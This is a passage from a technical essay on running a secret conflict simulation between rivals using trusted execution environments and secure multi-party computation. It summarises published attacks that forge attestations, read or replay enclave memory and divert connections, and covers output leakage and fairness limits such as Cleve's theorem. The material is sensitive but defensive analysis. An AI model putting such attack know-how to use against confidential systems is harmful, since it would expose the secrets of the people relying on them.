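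In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to fix one such attack because it fell outside its threat model, the published list of attacks that the product should withstand. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 as an extra precaution against another physical attack, which it still calls out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that TEEs are supposed to protect against physical access. Most cloud customers can accept this gap because their provider has no reason to attack them, but a rival who holds the machine does have a reason.

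### Devices attached to the memory

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that a hobbyist could use second-hand equipment to build a device for under $1,000 that spies on a server's memory. An earlier estimate put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system. The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

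Chuang and colleagues used these repeated values to work out the key behind an Intel machine's attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, including one with no TEE. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU programs without protection while every check passed. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. Intel and AMD consider the attack out of scope, and Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing chips.

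TEE.fail only reads memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest through software.

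On Intel machines, De Meulemeester and colleagues copied a victim's memory in readable form and then restored the original data, so the victim kept running with a valid attestation. This works only in the default mode of TDX, Intel's current TEE. But in both that mode and a stricter one, they could run their own program with the attestation of a trusted one. The stricter mode therefore wouldn't help A much, because A would check the forged attestation, find nothing wrong and send its secrets to B's program.

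### Attacks through the host's software

The holder may not have to open the case. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE, that requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the machine), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The machine's owner can arrange all three. The attack interferes with the table that records who may use each part of memory. The machine starts without reporting an error, but the host can then read and change protected data.

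According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the ETH Zurich team's Mior attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one recent AMD server chip. The team also gave a malicious program the attestation of a harmless one. Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, requires only control of the hypervisor but exposes less. It recovers data left in the processor, which in one test included a disk-encryption key.

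AMD's low-level fixes for both attacks are dated August 12, three months before the attacks became public. Server makers also have to distribute BIOS updates, which AMD planned to send them in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior.

A could insist on a machine with every available update, but that protects it only against flaws that the makers have already fixed. Researchers published at least three other breaks of AMD's TEE in 2026: Fabricked, *Staleus* (2026) and BreakFAST. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (*BreakFAST*, 2026) told AMD about their attack in September 2025 and kept it secret until May 2026. A government that had found the same flaw could have used it during those months. Kovacs (*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software too, in a month when Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities and had no fix ready for some of them.

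An update also can't make a stolen key secret again. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret that an older AMD server chip uses to derive its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could probably sign an attestation that the chip is running the newest firmware, even if it isn't.

### Watching from outside and diverting the connection

A host can learn secrets without reading any protected memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered an encryption key by watching which parts of memory a program used and when, which is a side-channel attack. They also worked out what users had asked a LLaMA language model, which was possible because the model looks up each token at a different place in a table. In a conflict simulation, the same technique could reveal the orders that A's agent reads.

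Chip makers usually leave it to programmers to defend against side channels. For instance, AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* puts one group of side channels out of scope. The simulation's programmers could hide which entry of the embedding table a lookup uses by reading the whole table each time, as a circuit does. In a language model with 70 billion parameters, the table typically holds about a billion of them, so this would add less than 2% to the work for each token. The code that splits text into tokens would also have to hide which entries it uses.

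A's data may also end up on the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. In the attack, a customer checks the attestation of a genuine machine but encrypts its data for a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected real services, including one that Meta runs for WhatsApp. The IETF, which sets internet standards, is working on a protocol with machine-checked proofs.

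Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that redirecting a connection to another TEE running the same program is dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack the second machine. But B could easily own the second machine. Even if the agreed simulation ran in a neutral country, B could physically compromise a server on its own premises and redirect A's connection to it.

### Stolen inputs and rigged verdicts

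With these attacks, B can steal A's input from the real simulation, or forge an attestation and run a different program to rig the verdict.

| Attack | Steals from the real simulation | Forges an attestation | Remedy for existing machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | Yes | Yes | None in the memory encryption |
| DDRop | Yes, in TDX's default mode | Yes, on TDX | Stricter mode, which prevents only the theft |
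| Mior | Yes | Yes | AMD firmware and a BIOS update |
| Skyfall | Partly | No | AMD microcode and a BIOS update |
| TDXRay | Partly | No | Code that hides its use of memory |

A forged attestation is the more dangerous of the two because it leads A to send its input straight to B's program, which can then report any verdict. Suppose the sides divide a prize of 100 according to the forecast, and an honest simulation would give A a 0.6 chance of winning. If B's program reports 0.5 instead, B gains an extra 10, and A would probably blame the model for the disappointing result. The program could also use A's secrets to estimate the lowest forecast that A would accept.

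A breach does more harm if A never discovers it. In the earlier deposit example, having A's plans makes war worth 70 to B, while the settlement is worth 40, so B would attack. If A discovers the theft, it can move its reserves and change its plans. If this reduces B's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5, war is worth only 30 to B, and B does better to keep the settlement. Some secrets are much harder to change than plans, such as a flaw in a radar system or the parameters of an AI agent. There is also a risk that A, on discovering the theft, will strike before B can use what it has stolen.

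A rigged verdict does A little harm if A notices, since it can reject the result and go back to bargaining. If it doesn't notice, it may give up territory for nothing. Deposits and sanctions work only if someone detects the cheating. Stephenson and colleagues calculated a limit on the value of a secret in a TEE, and it falls to zero as the chance of detection does. The attacks above leave few signs, and with a stolen attestation key, B wouldn't have to touch the agreed machine at all.

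### A jointly guarded site

The most direct defense is to keep the machine where neither side can be alone with it. Both sides post guards, and together they install the BIOS, the hypervisor and the simulation from code that both have checked. The guards prevent TEE.fail and DDRop on that machine, because both attacks require someone to attach a device. Joint control of the software prevents Mior, Skyfall and TDXRay. The machine also doesn't need a network, because each side can carry its input into the room on a drive. B then has no connection to divert, and A can see which machine it is using.

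B could still tamper with the machine before it arrives. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant a device while a server is in transit. To reduce this risk, the sides could buy twenty servers from ordinary suppliers, pick one at random to use and take the other nineteen apart. If B has tampered with one server, there is a 5% chance that the sides will use it. If B has tampered with many, the inspectors have many chances to find a device. They would probably miss a change inside a chip, but such a change couldn't send data out of a sealed room except through the verdict.

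This arrangement requires trust in the guards and inspectors. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so a bribed guard would need only a few minutes alone with the machine. The country that hosts the site could also seize it during the run. The rivals could reduce that risk by building the site across their shared border, as Liu and colleagues suggest for data centers that run MPC.

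With guards this good, the TEE is only a second line of defense, because an ordinary computer in the same room would also keep the secrets if nobody tampered with it. AI agents have no guards of their own, so they would have to rely on people or companies for them.

### Proof of location

If the sides can't guard the machine, they can ask for evidence of where it is. An ordinary attestation identifies the program and the type of chip but not the building. Rezabek and colleagues compare it with a second attestation from a TPM, a separate security chip certified by the cloud company. Both attestations record some of the same facts about how the machine started, and the design links them cryptographically. This prevents B from combining a TEE in its own basement with a TPM in a trusted data center.

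Sakurai proposes a simpler method, in which the organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, and A checks that the number in the attestation matches. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor, so a key stolen from the server in B's basement would come with the wrong number. Sakurai's method adds about five milliseconds, while Rezabek and colleagues' method can take about half a second for the TPM's signature alone.

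Rivals who don't want to rely on one organization could sign the number jointly. Both would visit the machine once, and A would accept only a processor that both sides had certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, does something similar on a larger scale. Its members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must vote to add it to a shared register.

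Proof of location prevents diversion to an uncertified machine and makes keys stolen from such machines useless. It does not stop an attack at the certified site, including one through the host's software. If B extracts a processor's key before the organization certifies that processor, B can forge its attestations from anywhere. GPUs also need proof of location, because Chuang and colleagues passed a check with an attestation borrowed from another computer's GPU, and Sakurai's tool covers only processors.

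With this method, both sides must also trust the owner of the site. Rezabek and colleagues rely on a cloud company's concern for its reputation, which is as weak a safeguard for war plans here as it is with MPC's helper servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that authorities may compel a company to give them access to its hardware.

### Several machines and MPC between them

The sides could use two machines with chips from different makers. Each machine could run the whole simulation, or the sides could split their inputs into random pieces and give each machine one set. The table assumes that each machine has an independent 10% chance of a breach:

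| Arrangement | Chance that secrets leak | Chance that a false verdict goes unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | 10% | 10% |
| Two machines, both running the whole simulation | 19% | 1% |
| Two machines with random pieces | 1% | 19% |
| Two machines with random pieces and authentication tags | 1% | 1% |

Running the simulation on two machines with the same random numbers lets the sides compare the results, but a thief can then steal the secrets from either machine. Splitting the inputs between the machines requires MPC, with authentication tags to protect the verdict.

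Breaches of the two machines may not be independent, however. Mior and Skyfall affect only AMD chips, and Hornetz and colleagues studied only Intel's TEE, so using chips from two makers gives some protection against such flaws. But TEE.fail and DDRop work against both companies' TEEs. If 8 of the 10 percentage points come from flaws that both machines share, splitting the inputs reduces the chance of a leak only to about 8%.

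Who holds the machines therefore matters more than who made the chips. If A keeps one machine and B keeps the other, B would have to break into A's building to get A's pieces. This is ordinary two-party MPC with each side's software inside a TEE, and a malicious-secure protocol protects A even if B fully controls its own machine. The sides shouldn't rely on attestation to justify using a faster semi-honest protocol, because B could forge an attestation that it is following the protocol and then cheat.

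The TEEs can still protect the secrets from future codebreaking. If the two TEEs encrypt their MPC messages to each other, B can record only the outer layer of encryption. To get at the messages underneath, B must break into its own TEE during the run or break both layers later.

A TEE could also act as the dealer for MPC. Large language models would run much faster this way than under MPC without a dealer. But if B broke into the TEE, it could work out A's input, so the TEE would have to be kept at a jointly guarded site. The site would also need very fast connections to both sides.

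### Destroying the machine

Destroying the machine after the simulation prevents anyone from searching it for leftover data. It also stops B from extracting the attestation key later and using it to cheat when the rivals repeat the simulation. An eight-GPU server costs roughly half a million dollars, which is tiny compared with the value of a province. Both sides have to watch the destruction, and A has to trust that B hasn't swapped the machine for an identical one. A swap is easier to rule out if the machine never leaves the guarded room.

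Destroying the machine doesn't undo a theft that has already happened, and it could remove the only evidence of one. The sides should therefore search the machine for hidden devices before they destroy it. If they find one, A at least knows that it needs to change its plans. Before the search, they should switch off the power and wait, because ordinary memory loses its contents within minutes and an inspector who opened the machine too soon might be able to read what was left.

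## What the verdict itself gives away

Even if the sides guard the machine perfectly and destroy it afterwards, both still know the verdict. Each can combine it with its own input to infer something about the other side's input. This is called output leakage, and no protocol can prevent it, because even an ideal trusted party announces the verdict. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) points out that the problem is the same for MPC, trusted third parties and secure hardware.

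Standard definitions of security don't limit how much a verdict can reveal about the inputs. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, studied the average salary, which Boston had computed with MPC to measure its gender pay gap. If only two people take part, each can work out the other's salary from the average. If five other people take part as well, an attacker's uncertainty about any one salary falls by less than 5%. Two rivals running a conflict simulation have no other participants to obscure their inputs, so they have to choose carefully what to release.

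### Guessing B's strength

Suppose each side's strength is a single number, the higher number wins, and ties go to B. A's strength is 60, and A considers B's equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. A learns from the verdict that B's strength is between 1 and 59 if A wins, or between 60 and 100 if B wins.

One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. "A wins" leaves 59 of the 100 values, so A learns log₂(100/59), or 0.76 bits. "B wins" leaves 41, so A learns 1.29 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each verdict, comes to 0.98 bits. A two-valued verdict cannot reveal more than one bit on average, but an unlikely verdict can reveal much more. For example, if A's strength is 2 and A wins, B's strength must be 1.

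A can learn B's exact strength by running the comparison repeatedly with invented strengths. Suppose B's strength is 73. A enters 51 and loses, then enters 76 and wins, so B's strength is between 51 and 75. Entering 64, 70, 73 and 74 narrows the range to 64–75, 70–75, 73–75 and then 73. Each run roughly halves the range, so seven runs are always enough for 100 values.

In some models, one side can work out the other's secret inputs from a single result if it chooses its own input well. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) gives an example in which three parties enter numbers x, y and z from 1 to 30 and learn x(2y + z) + 2z. If the first party enters 2, the output is 4(y + z), which reveals only the sum of the other two numbers. If it enters 15, the output is 30y + 17z, which is different for every pair of y and z, so the first party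 learns both numbers. A war model with thousands of input fields could also have inputs that reveal the other side's data, and the two sides should search for them before agreeing to use the model.

### The hidden exploit

Even a verdict of a few bits can do a lot of harm if it helps reveal an important secret. One participant in the forum discussion about simulated wars imagined a side that believes its army is overwhelmingly stronger than its rival's. When a trusted third party reports that the rival has a 50% chance of winning, the first side infers that the rival has a hidden exploit, such as a way to crash the first side's computers, and searches for it.

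Suppose A would win with probability 0.95 against an ordinary B, but only 0.5 if B has an exploit, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has one. If the forecast is 0.5, A learns that B has an exploit. This is only 3.3 bits of information, but it may be enough for A to find and fix the flaw. If A does fix it, then with the usual prize of 100 and war costs of 20 each, war would be worth 75 to A, so A would reject an even split.

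Another participant proposed that the sides sign treaties covering every possible verdict before the simulation runs. A would still learn about the exploit, but it would already have agreed to give up half the prize, much as it might have done after a real war.

The first participant doubted that A would sign, and tested the idea with a small game. War costs the winner 2 and the loser 10, and the winner also takes 20 from the loser. B has an exploit half the time, and A can always remove it by paying 3 for an audit. If B always proposes a simulation, A gets 10 on average by accepting, but 15 by auditing and then attacking. The game has 17 equilibria, and the sides sometimes fight in every one.

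This result depends heavily on the winner's war costs being low. In the example with war costs of 20, let q be the probability that B has an exploit. The treaty is worth 95 − 45q to A, while a free and perfect audit followed by war is worth 75, so A prefers the treaty unless q is above 44%. But A could also stall, audit its systems and sign afterwards. With q at 10%, this is worthwhile if the audit costs less than 4.5.

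The first participant also worried that the scheme might work only once. If B's exploit wins it a good settlement, A will look for the flaw, and B can't count on the same exploit in the next dispute. A real war would also have used up the exploit, but B might have wanted to save it for a more important conflict, and a treaty about the present dispute doesn't compensate B for losing it.

### Choosing what to release

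A forecast can reveal much more than who would win. Suppose luck matters and A's chance of winning is a/(a + b), where a and b are the two sides' strengths. A knows its own strength is 60. If the forecast gives A a 0.6 chance of winning, A can solve 60/(60 + b) = 0.6 and find that B's strength is exactly 40.

A can work out B's secret from the published probability whenever the secret is a single number, each value gives a different probability, and the sides publish enough digits. If B has several secrets, A may learn only how they combine. Under Lanchester's square law, for example, A might learn B's overall score but not whether B has many ordinary units or fewer, better ones. A forecast from only 100 simulated wars also reveals a little less, because its typical error of five percentage points would make it hard to tell a strength of 40 from 35 or 45.

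The table shows what A learns from different kinds of verdict when its strength is 60:

| What the sides release | Possible strengths left if B's is 40 | Average information about B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact probability | 1 | 6.6 bits |
| The probability to the nearest 10% | 17 | 2.6 bits |
| The name of the favorite | 59 | 0.98 bits |
| One winner, drawn at random with the forecast odds | 100 | 0.09 bits |

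Dividing the prize in proportion to the forecast reveals the forecast, since anyone can calculate it from the shares. A written explanation from a language model acting as referee could reveal even more.

To draw a winner, the circuit computes the probability p that A wins but keeps it hidden. It combines random bits from both sides into a random number between 0 and 1, and names A the winner if that number is below p. Running the random attrition model once also draws a winner with the same probability, without computing p. The result rules nothing out, but it does change A's average estimate of B's strength, which falls from 50.5 to 42.5 if A wins and rises to 62 if B wins. In the exploit example, a win for B raises A's suspicion from 10% to 53%, rather than making A certain.

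The side that loses the draw gets nothing, so it may still prefer to fight. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, for example, fighting is still worth 40 to it after it loses the draw. With a 60–40 split, both sides do better by keeping the peace. The draw therefore leaks the least but relies most on the sides' ability to bind themselves to the result.

A compromise is to round A's share randomly up or down to a multiple of 20. If A's chance is 0.65, A gets 60 three times out of four and 80 otherwise, which averages 65. Either share is within 20 of the forecast, so neither side would gain by fighting over it. A share of 60 shows only that the forecast was between 0.4 and 0.8, which leaves 74 possible strengths for B.

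### Measuring the leak

Counting bits is one method from quantitative information flow, a field that uses information theory and probability to measure how much of a secret leaks (*Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions*, 2020). Another, min-entropy, uses the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. In the first comparison, A's chance of guessing B's exact strength doubles on average, from 1% to 2%.

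Ah-Fat and Huth also use g-entropy, a measure based on how much the attacker gains from its best guess. This suits a war better than counting bits. Suppose A gains 10 by attacking an unguarded mountain pass and loses 12 by attacking a guarded one. At even odds, A expects to lose 1 and doesn't attack. If the verdict raises the chance that the pass is unguarded to 60%, A expects to gain 1.2 and attacks, although it has learned only 0.03 bits.

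All these measures depend on what the attacker believed beforehand. Ah-Fat and Huth assume that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs, but B doesn't know what A's spies have already found. B might therefore approve a verdict that seems harmless but lets A work out B's secrets when combined with what the spies found.

Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much the verdict can depend on anyone's input. For a conflict simulation, it would require that any change to one side's input changes the probability of any verdict by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and the guarantee holds whatever the other side already knows.

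For a simple example, suppose A attacks either the north or the south, B defends one of them, and the attack succeeds if they choose differently. An exact verdict reveals B's choice to A. To prevent this, the circuit can sometimes reverse the verdict, giving the true one with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Alternatively, each side can randomly reverse its own choice with the same odds and publish the result:

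| ε | Correct verdicts, noise added inside the circuit | Correct verdicts, each side adds its own noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

*Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) proved that the sides can do no better than adding noise separately if privacy must hold against unlimited computing power. MPC can do better because it relies on hard mathematical problems. *Channels of Small Log-Ratio Leakage and Characterization of Two-Party Differentially Private Computation* (2021) shows that adding noise inside the computation gives the best possible privacy for this function, up to a constant factor.

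But even this is a poor tradeoff, because the sides can't make A's guess about B's position less accurate without making the verdict less accurate too. If A thought B's two possible positions equally likely beforehand, a verdict that is correct 73% of the time lets A guess B's position correctly 73% of the time.

Adding noise to a win probability is no easier. In a survey of 10,000 people, each person barely affects the average, so a little noise hides their answer. In a war forecast, B's input could move the probability by almost 100 percentage points. The usual method would then add noise with an average size of about 100/ε points, which makes the forecast useless at ε = 1. Reducing the average error to 10 points takes ε = 10, but B would then have very little privacy, because its input could change the probability of a verdict by a factor of 22,000.

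Drawing a winner works much better because the randomness of battle already provides the noise. In the example where A's strength is 60, A's chance of winning ranges from 0.375 to 0.984, depending on B's strength. B's chance can therefore vary by a factor of 38, which gives an ε of about 3.6. If the circuit keeps each side's chance between 0.1 and 0.9, the factor is at most 9 and ε is 2.2. A side whose true chance is 0.95 then loses five points on average, much less than it would lose by going to war.

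### Running time, input size and refusals

The sides can leak information without publishing it. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a leak in a Google system that adds up data inside TEEs. In one test, an encrypted message was 190 bytes long if a user's record belonged to a category already in the data, and 217 bytes if the category was new. An insider who had planted all the other records could tell whether the category was new without decrypting anything. The program's memory use revealed similar information.

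Bell-Clark and colleagues add a random amount of padding to each message. Two rivals need only one short verdict, so they can give it a fixed length, and they should also release it at a fixed time. If a simulation might take up to 11 hours, for instance, the program could always announce the result 12 hours after starting. A language model that sends its answer word by word would be a bad choice, since *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal what a conversation is about.

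Input size is harder to hide completely. *Hiding the Input-Size in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Lindell, Nissim and Orlandi, 2012) proved that, in general, some information about it must be revealed. With a fixed limit of 1,000 units, each side learns only one thing about the other's input size, which is that it is no more than 1,000. But if A asks to raise the limit to 5,000, B learns something from the request. The sides should therefore choose a limit far above any plausible army size.

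*BlindStep* (2026), a protocol for private reasoning over two parties' data, has a similar limit and stops if the data don't fit. Its security analysis lists that stop signal as a leak, along with the public settings, the shape of the computation and the permitted outputs. Rivals could attach a similar list to their treaty so that each knows what it reveals besides the verdict.

Refusing to take part can also reveal information. Suppose B agrees to a simulation every year while it has a working exploit, then refuses just after A updates its software. A will suspect that the update fixed something important. The sides could reduce this leak by agreeing years in advance to run the simulation on fixed dates, with a penalty for missing one. But a side with a valuable enough secret would accept the penalty, and its rival would infer that it was hiding something.

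### Single runs and committed inputs

Limiting the sides to one run stops A from finding B's strength by trial and error. With MPC, B can enforce the limit by refusing to run the protocol again. If A quits early and asks for a restart, B should count the interrupted attempt as a run, since A may have learned something from it. With TEEs, Bell-Clark and colleagues' system can enforce the limit through a separate key service that lets a program process a set of data only once.

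A strict limit conflicts with repeating the simulation as forces change. In the example, five yearly draws would reveal less than half a bit on average, but in the worst case the factor of 9 for capped odds could grow to 9⁵, or about 59,000. The leak adds up only for secrets that stay the same between runs.

If the sides allow several runs, they can commit to their inputs first. Each publishes a hash of its input combined with a random string, and the circuit checks that the input matches the hash. This prevents A from entering 51 in one run and 76 in the next. Repeating the comparison with the same inputs gives the same answer, so A learns nothing new. For a random draw, the sides also have to commit to their random numbers, or A could repeat the draw many times and estimate the odds.

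A could still commit to a false strength from the start to learn more about B's. If the treaty gives the whole prize to the winner, however, A would risk the prize for little extra information. Entering 51 instead of its true 60 raises the average information A gets from 0.98 bits to 1 bit, but A loses the prize whenever B's strength is between 51 and 59.

### Checking the verdict before releasing it

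The circuit could also check how much a verdict would reveal before releasing it. In *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation*, Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues (2012) let each party set a limit, such as 5%, on the probability that any other party can assign to any value of the first party's secret.

In the strength-guessing example, suppose A's strength is 90 and the threshold is 5%. "A wins" leaves 89 possible values for B, which is acceptable, but "B wins" leaves only 11, each with a probability of about 9%. If the circuit withheld only the second verdict, A would know from its absence that B had won, so the circuit has to withhold both. At this threshold, A gets a verdict only if its strength is between 21 and 81, or is 1. With a strength of 1, A always loses, so the verdict tells it nothing about B.

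Mardziel and colleagues prevent a further leak by hiding from each party whether the others received an answer. If B knew that A had received nothing, B could infer that A was either very weak or very strong. This can't be hidden when the verdict decides who governs a province, because everyone can see whether there has been a settlement.

The check could instead run before the simulation, but it would then have to cover every strength A might have. If A's strength were 2, a win would reveal B's strength exactly, so the check would always reject the comparison. With capped odds, neither result of a draw can raise the probability of any particular strength from 1% to more than 9%, whatever A enters. The draw therefore always passes a threshold of 10%, and nobody ever has to refuse.

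Neither side could check every possible input to a realistic war model. Mardziel and colleagues warn that tracking beliefs is already orders of magnitude slower than computing an answer, and doing it inside MPC would be slower still. The two sides would have to rely on samples. Before agreeing to the model, each could run it unencrypted against thousands of invented opponents and train an AI system to guess the opponents' secrets from the verdicts. This test can reveal a bad output format, but it can miss a rare input whose verdict exposes a particular weak point.

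## Quitting early and feeding in false inputs

In a two-party protocol, one side normally sees the verdict first and can quit before the other side gets it. If only B receives the verdict, it is no use to A, even if it reveals little private information. Either side can also enter false data, and the simulation then predicts a war between armies that differ from the real ones.

### The last message

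In a garbled circuit, B decodes the verdict and then returns a label that lets A read it. With secret sharing, the sides finish by exchanging their shares of the verdict, and a side that receives a share before sending its own has the answer. Either way, the side that learns the verdict first can quit before the other learns it and blame the network. Authentication tags don't help, because they catch altered messages but not missing ones. *Fairness in an Unfair World*, by Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, gives the example of a bidder who learns before the others that she has lost an auction, claims a network failure, and tries again with a bid just above the winning one.

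A protocol is fair if either both sides get the verdict or neither does. The usual standard for two malicious parties doesn't require this. Moran, Naor and Segev (2015) explain in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that this standard compares the protocol with a weaker referee, who tells the cheat the result first and then lets the cheat decide whether the honest side hears it.

In a conflict simulation, the loser is the one with a reason to quit, since the winner wants its rival to know the result. Suppose the sides draw one winner for the whole prize of 100, A wins with probability 0.6, war costs each side 20, and B sees the draw first. What B gains by quitting after a loss depends on what the treaty says happens next:

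| If B quits after losing the draw | Average value to A | Average value to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sides go to war | 24 | 52 |
| They draw once more, and the second draw is final | 36 | 64 |
| B forfeits the prize | 60 | 40 |

Under the first two rules, A does worse than the 40 it would get by fighting at the start, so it should refuse to take part. Under the third, B gains nothing by quitting. Accepting the forfeit also takes no more self-restraint than accepting a lost draw, which B must be able to do anyway.

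It is hard to prove who quit. A could stop the protocol and then claim the prize, and outsiders can't tell a cable that failed by accident from one that B cut. Even with the forfeit rule, the protocol still needs hard mathematical problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping* considers protocols that only have to stop a cheat from making its preferred result more likely. It shows that if one of them keeps the cheat's advantage clearly below 25 percentage points, then some problems with easily checked solutions must be too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

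### Cleve's theorem

Suppose A and B want to toss a fair coin over a network. In a protocol by the cryptographer Manuel Blum, A commits to a secret bit, B announces a bit, and A then reveals its bit. The result is the XOR of the two. A knows the result before B does, so if A wants a 1, it can refuse to reveal its bit whenever the result is 0. If B then tosses a coin alone to replace the missing result, A gets a 1 three times out of four.

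More rounds reduce this bias but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party coin toss with r rounds, one side can bias the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2), assuming that two honest sides always agree.

The proof uses the backup bit that each side has at every point in the protocol, which it will use as the result if the other side quits. Before the sides exchange any messages, their backup bits are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. At the end they always match, so the probability of a match must rise from 1/2 to 1 over the 2r messages.

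Consider a message from A that will change B's backup bit from b to b′. A already knows its own backup bit, a. If A wants a 1, it can use this strategy:

- If a is 1, send the message and then quit, which leaves B with b′.
- If a is 0, quit at once, which leaves B with b.

If A wants a 0, it does the opposite. Adding up the biases from these two strategies gives

P(a = b′) − P(a = b),

which is exactly how much the message raises the probability of a match. The same is true of B's messages. Over the whole protocol these increases add up to 1/2. Cleve counts 4r such strategies, plus one more that quits at the start, so at least one of them must achieve a bias of (1/2)/(4r + 1), or 1/(8r + 2).

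A side can cheat by running the honest program and choosing when to stop, without breaking any encryption. Choudhuri and colleagues note that the limit holds even if both sides have secure processors.

The risk from quitting early arises when the circuit releases the name of the winner. The two million random numbers in the attrition model stay hidden inside the circuit, so a side that quits halfway has learned nothing that could guide its decision. With 100 rounds, the minimum bias under Cleve's theorem is about 0.12 percentage points, which is worth only 0.12 to a side competing for a prize of 100.

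### Hiding the decisive round

Cleve also described a protocol that repeats a toss like Blum's r times and takes the majority. Quitting changes the balance by at most one toss, so the bias is of order 1/√r. For more than twenty years, nobody knew whether a protocol could get closer to the minimum.

Moran and colleagues did so by hiding which round first gives the sides the result. The sides first use ordinary MPC to pick a secret round number and to split a list of bits between them. In each round, they then exchange shares, and each side uncovers one bit. Before the secret round, the two sides' bits are random and unrelated. From that round on, both sides get the same bit, which is the result. If one side quits, the other uses the last bit it uncovered.

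The cheat can gain only by quitting in the secret round, and it can't tell which round that is. Before then it has seen only meaningless bits, and afterwards the other side already has the result. In the simplest version, this limits the bias to 1/(2r), where r is the number of rounds. Secretly choosing which side learns the result first roughly halves the limit, to 1/(4r − c) for a small constant c. With 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.025 percentage points.

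According to Moran and colleagues, other researchers extended the method to functions of secret inputs. If the verdict has k possible values and the protocol runs for r rounds, it matches a fair referee to within an error of order k/√r, however many inputs are possible. When the verdict is only the winner's name, a million rounds brings the error to around 0.2%. Those rounds take about ten seconds between neighboring buildings, where each takes ten microseconds, but more than a day between continents. For some functions with very large inputs and outputs, no protocol can get the error below one half. A short verdict therefore reveals less and is easier to release fairly.

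### Models that allow complete fairness

Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008) showed in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, including the one in the millionaires' problem. Many cryptographers had thought Cleve's theorem ruled this out.

For the earlier comparison of strengths from 1 to 100, in which ties go to B, the protocol runs for 100 rounds after a preparation step. Each side learns the verdict in the round that matches its own strength. If one side quits before the other has its verdict, the other assumes the quitter's strength was about the number of the round in which it quit and works out the winner itself.

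If A's strength is 60 and B's is 73, A learns in round 60 that it has lost. If A quits at once, B assumes that A's strength was 60 and correctly concludes that B has won. If B's strength had been 40, B would have learned the verdict in round 40. Quitting before round 60 would only make A look weaker.

The number of rounds grows with the number of possible strengths. With 10,000 possible strengths and a tenth of a second per round, the protocol takes about 17 minutes. Comparing exact 64-bit Lanchester scores this way would take millions of years even if the two sides' computers were in neighboring buildings, so the sides would have to round their scores.

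This protocol also works for any other function with few possible inputs, as long as it doesn't contain an XOR. A function contains an XOR if each side has a first and a second input for which the result depends only on whether the sides make the same choice, both first or both second. Gordon and colleagues show that every function without an XOR is essentially a comparison of two scores. Lanchester's law contains no XOR, but the Colonel Blotto game does, because the plans Even, Concentrated and Counter are enough to produce one.

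Some functions that contain an XOR still allow complete fairness, and Asharov, Beimel and colleagues set out to identify all of them in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (2014). The Blotto game restricted to those three plans doesn't allow it. If either side picks a plan at random, A wins with probability 1/3 whatever the other side picks. A fair protocol for the game would therefore let the two sides toss a coin that comes up "A" a third of the time and that neither side can skew, which Cleve's argument also rules out.

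### Releasing the verdict slowly

With gradual release, each side holds an encrypted copy of the verdict, and the sides reveal the keys to each other one bit at a time. If B quits, both sides have about the same number of bits left to guess. This works for any verdict, but it becomes less fair as the gap in the two sides' computing power grows. If B quits with 50 bits missing and can test a trillion keys per second, it needs at most 19 minutes to find the right key. If A can test only a billion per second, it may need 13 days, and B could use that time to prepare an attack.

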